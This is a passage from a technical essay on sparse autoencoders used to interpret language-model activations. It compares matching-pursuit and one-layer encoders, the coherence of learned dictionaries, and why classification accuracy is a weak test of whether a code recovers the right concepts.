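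The failure at 5,000 atoms may also be weaker evidence about real SAEs than it seems. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained on 5,000 samples with 10 active atoms each, so each atom was active about ten times on average. The classical method also failed to learn the dictionary at this size. SAEs on language models usually train on hundreds of millions of tokens or more. The tests with 100 atoms and up to 100,000 samples are better evidence that ReLU and JumpReLU encoders learn bad dictionaries even when data are plentiful.

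### How encoder error becomes dictionary error

The two groups' results agree more than their conclusions do. With the true dictionary, solving for each code separately worked best in both sets of experiments. O'Neill and colleagues also tested models that had to learn the dictionary. In that test, the per-input solver on the SAE's atoms scored about the same as the SAE, as in the later swap. Sparse coding, which used a per-input solver throughout training, scored over 10 per cent higher than the SAE and learned better atoms.

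Both findings make sense if encoder errors lead to dictionary errors. During training, the decoder's atoms adjust to the codes the encoder produces. If interference makes unit i active when only atom j is present, the update moves atom i towards a_j. After many such updates, atom i is a mixture, and no decoder can recover the original concept from it. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect and also the reverse, in which a bad dictionary limits the codes.

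The gain from replacing the encoder for an existing dictionary therefore depends on how good the atoms are. NNOMP can correct false detections and distorted values relative to those atoms, but not the atoms' directions. Someone still choosing how to train an SAE gains more from using a better decoder during training than afterwards, provided the extra computation is feasible.

A learned dictionary can still be a good starting point for the classical method. With 100 atoms, Barin-Pacela and colleagues initialised the classical method with a TopK SAE's atoms, and it reached a score of 0.94 within five rounds of dictionary updates, compared with about 50 rounds from random atoms.

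### Training with matching pursuit

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, built this kind of training into an SAE, which they call MP-SAE. Its encoder has no weights of its own. At each step it selects an atom by the same rule as NNOMP, adds the atom's inner product with the residual to that atom's coefficient, and updates the residual, without any refitting. The encoder runs for a fixed number of steps, and training backpropagates through all of them to adjust the dictionary.

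For y = 2a₁ + a₂ in the 120-degree dictionary, MP-SAE selects atom 1 with a coefficient of 1.5 and then atom 2 with 0.75. Because it can select the same atoms again, two more steps bring the coefficients to 1.875 and 0.9375, and the code approaches (2, 1).

Positive overlaps are harder to correct. If a₁ᵀa₂ = 0.5 instead, the first two steps for the same code give atom 1 a coefficient of 2.5 and atom 2 a coefficient of 0.75. Atom 1 now has a negative inner product with the residual, so the algorithm will not select it again, and its coefficient stays too high. NNOMP would return the correct coefficients, 2 and 1, after its refit. Barin-Pacela and colleagues raise the same objection to MP-SAE and add that it cannot remove an atom after selecting it.

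Costa and colleagues compared MP-SAE with four one-layer SAEs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The one-layer SAEs used ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK (which applies the TopK limit across a batch of inputs). With 1,000 atoms, MP-SAE reconstructed the digits better than the others at every level of sparsity, even though it had about half as many parameters. With 10 active atoms, its reconstructions kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others levelled off. It tended to select atoms resembling whole digits first, then pen strokes that corrected the details.

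A companion paper by the same five authors, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), extends the comparison to four vision models, with 25 atoms per activation dimension. MP-SAE again explained more of the variance at comparable sparsity. It also kept improving when it was allowed more steps than in training, which is guaranteed because every matching pursuit step with a nonzero coefficient lowers the error. TopK SAEs sometimes got worse with more active atoms than in training.

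The two papers also compare the dictionaries themselves, using the cumulative coherence μ₁. MP-SAE's full dictionary was more coherent than those of the one-layer SAEs. Yet the atoms it selected for any one input were less coherent with each other. (A sentence in the appendix of Costa and colleagues reverses this result, but the caption beside it and the main text of both papers agree.)

The selection rule helps explain this. Just after MP-SAE selects an atom a, the residual ρ is orthogonal to it. Let b be another atom with aᵀb = g. Then

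bᵀρ = (b − g·a)ᵀρ ≤ √(1 − g²)·‖ρ‖.

For g = 0.95 the inner product is at most 0.31 times the length of the residual, so matching pursuit will rarely select b next. A one-layer encoder doesn't compute a residual, so training can avoid false detections only by changing the encoder's rows or moving the atoms apart.

MP-SAE can therefore keep two closely aligned atoms for two similar concepts. The same mechanism makes it more likely to miss one of the atoms when both concepts occur together, so low coherence among the selected atoms does not prove that the selection is right. Tied one-step thresholding would be a poor decoder for such a dictionary.

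*From Flat to Hierarchical* tested SAEs on synthetic data with 20 known concepts in a two-level hierarchy. Eleven of the concepts were parents, and three of those had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs learned child atoms that were shifted towards their parents. MP-SAE recovered the overlaps within each level and the separation between levels when the overlaps were low or moderate, but did worse on both when they were high. The paper does not claim that MP-SAE is a better SAE in general, and notes that greedy selection may be fragile under extreme noise.

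All these comparisons change the encoder and the dictionary together, so they show the value of training with matching pursuit, not of switching to it after training. Vafaii and colleagues propose *BeFOND*, a model with no encoder. It assumes binary codes and repeatedly updates the probability that each atom is active, lowering it when other atoms already explain the same part of the activation. They also prove that if an atom is neither orthogonal nor parallel to some other atom, no function of a single linear projection of y can give, for every y, the exact probability that the atom is active.

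On activations from Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND beat the SAEs in the comparison at detecting concepts from single units. With 524,000 atoms, it matched published SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens after training on about 6 million. Much of this advantage may come from how it learns the dictionary. Its update rule is designed to help rare atoms learn as fast as common ones, and on synthetic data BeFOND needed far fewer samples than versions with ordinary gradient updates. Vafaii and colleagues describe earlier results with iterative inference on language models as mixed.

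### Raising coherence directly

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the coherence of the true dictionary while keeping everything else the same. They used 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions with 16 active at a time, and built each atom from a random direction u_j and a direction v common to all of them:

a_j ∝ √(1−ρ)·u_j + √ρ·v.

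Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1, roughly equal to the typical overlap between two atoms. At ρ = 0, every type of SAE in the study worked reasonably well. At ρ = 0.9, a TopK SAE with 16 active units explained 47 per cent of the variance, and 97.7 per cent of its atoms stopped activating.

The paper proposes a modified ReLU SAE, the adaptive elastic net SAE, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients and gives each unit its own ℓ₁ penalty, lower for units that are active more often. At about the same sparsity, 41 per cent of its atoms were dead and it explained 51 per cent of the variance. With about 32 active units, the difference in explained variance was larger, 67 per cent against 55. None of the SAEs were trained with the extra losses that normally prevent dead units in TopK SAEs, so the comparison probably makes TopK look worse than it is in practice.

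Chaudhry and colleagues argue that high coherence makes sparse codes so sensitive to small changes in y that a one-layer encoder cannot reproduce the codes. But the atoms at ρ = 0.9 have the same form as those in the earlier example with a shared direction u, which free weights could cancel, though this would add some noise. A one-layer encoder with such weights would have about the same interference at ρ = 0.9 as at ρ = 0. The experiment is therefore good evidence that coherence disrupts training, but it does not show that one layer could not decode these atoms.

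It also shows that reconstruction is a poor measure of support recovery. The TopK SAE explained nearly half the variance, even though only about 24 of its atoms survived and 16 of those were active on every input. Such a code can hardly identify which of 1,024 true atoms were present.

### Coherence in trained dictionaries

Trained SAEs have very high coherence. Chaudhry and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 atoms on the 512-dimensional activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. With 32 active atoms, the TopK dictionary had a coherence of 0.989 and their own SAE's dictionary had a coherence of 0.963, while the Welch bound is 0.041. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 atoms in 4,096 dimensions, TopK dictionaries had a coherence of 1.000 to three decimal places, so at least two atoms in each were practically identical. The Welch bound for that size is 0.015.

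For all these dictionaries, the coherence guarantee covers only one active atom, as it does whenever μ is at least 1/3. The extreme pairs are atypical. In the Pythia TopK dictionary, the 90th percentile of the paper's coherence measure was 0.329. Removing the near-duplicates would lower the coherence, but even at 0.329 the guarantee would cover only two active atoms, which is too few to be useful.

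The best level of coherence is unclear. Chaudhry and colleagues count a higher 90th percentile as better for Pythia and a lower one as better for Llama. On Llama, their SAE with about 34 active atoms had a coherence of 0.585, much lower than TopK's, but it explained only 20 per cent of the variance, while TopK explained 51 per cent. MP-SAE's results also suggest that a coherent dictionary can be useful with the right decoder. The coherence figures are harder still to interpret because 80 to 88 per cent of the Llama TopK atoms were dead, so percentiles over the full dictionary would mostly describe unused atoms.

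### Why classification is a different test

Researchers often judge codes for real activations by how well a classifier can use them, and by this standard a very simple encoder can look as good as a solver. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, found that soft thresholding could rival sparse coding on image classification.

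That result is consistent with the failures of thresholding as a decoder. A classifier combines many units, so it does not need one unit per concept. It can learn to discount a false activation that always accompanies the same atom, and it can use several distorted values together. But when someone reads a code as a list of the concepts present in an activation, every false activation adds a wrong item to the list.

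In one extreme case from the synthetic experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the mean correlation between the true codes and the output of a linear map trained on them fell to 0.07 as the number of atoms grew. The map still separated inputs by a single label with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.93, where 0.5 is chance.

On language models, they trained classifiers for eight text datasets. For Pythia-70M, SAE codes and raw activations gave the same accuracy, 92.21 per cent, and codes from the classical dictionary-learning method gave 92.38. For Gemma-2-2B, the classical method reached 95.79 per cent, a TopK SAE 94.63 and the raw activations 95.62. Raw activations involve no decoding, so accuracy this close to theirs is weak evidence that a code has the right support. A more direct check is to build activations from known codes, as described above, and measure the encoder's precision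 and recall on them.
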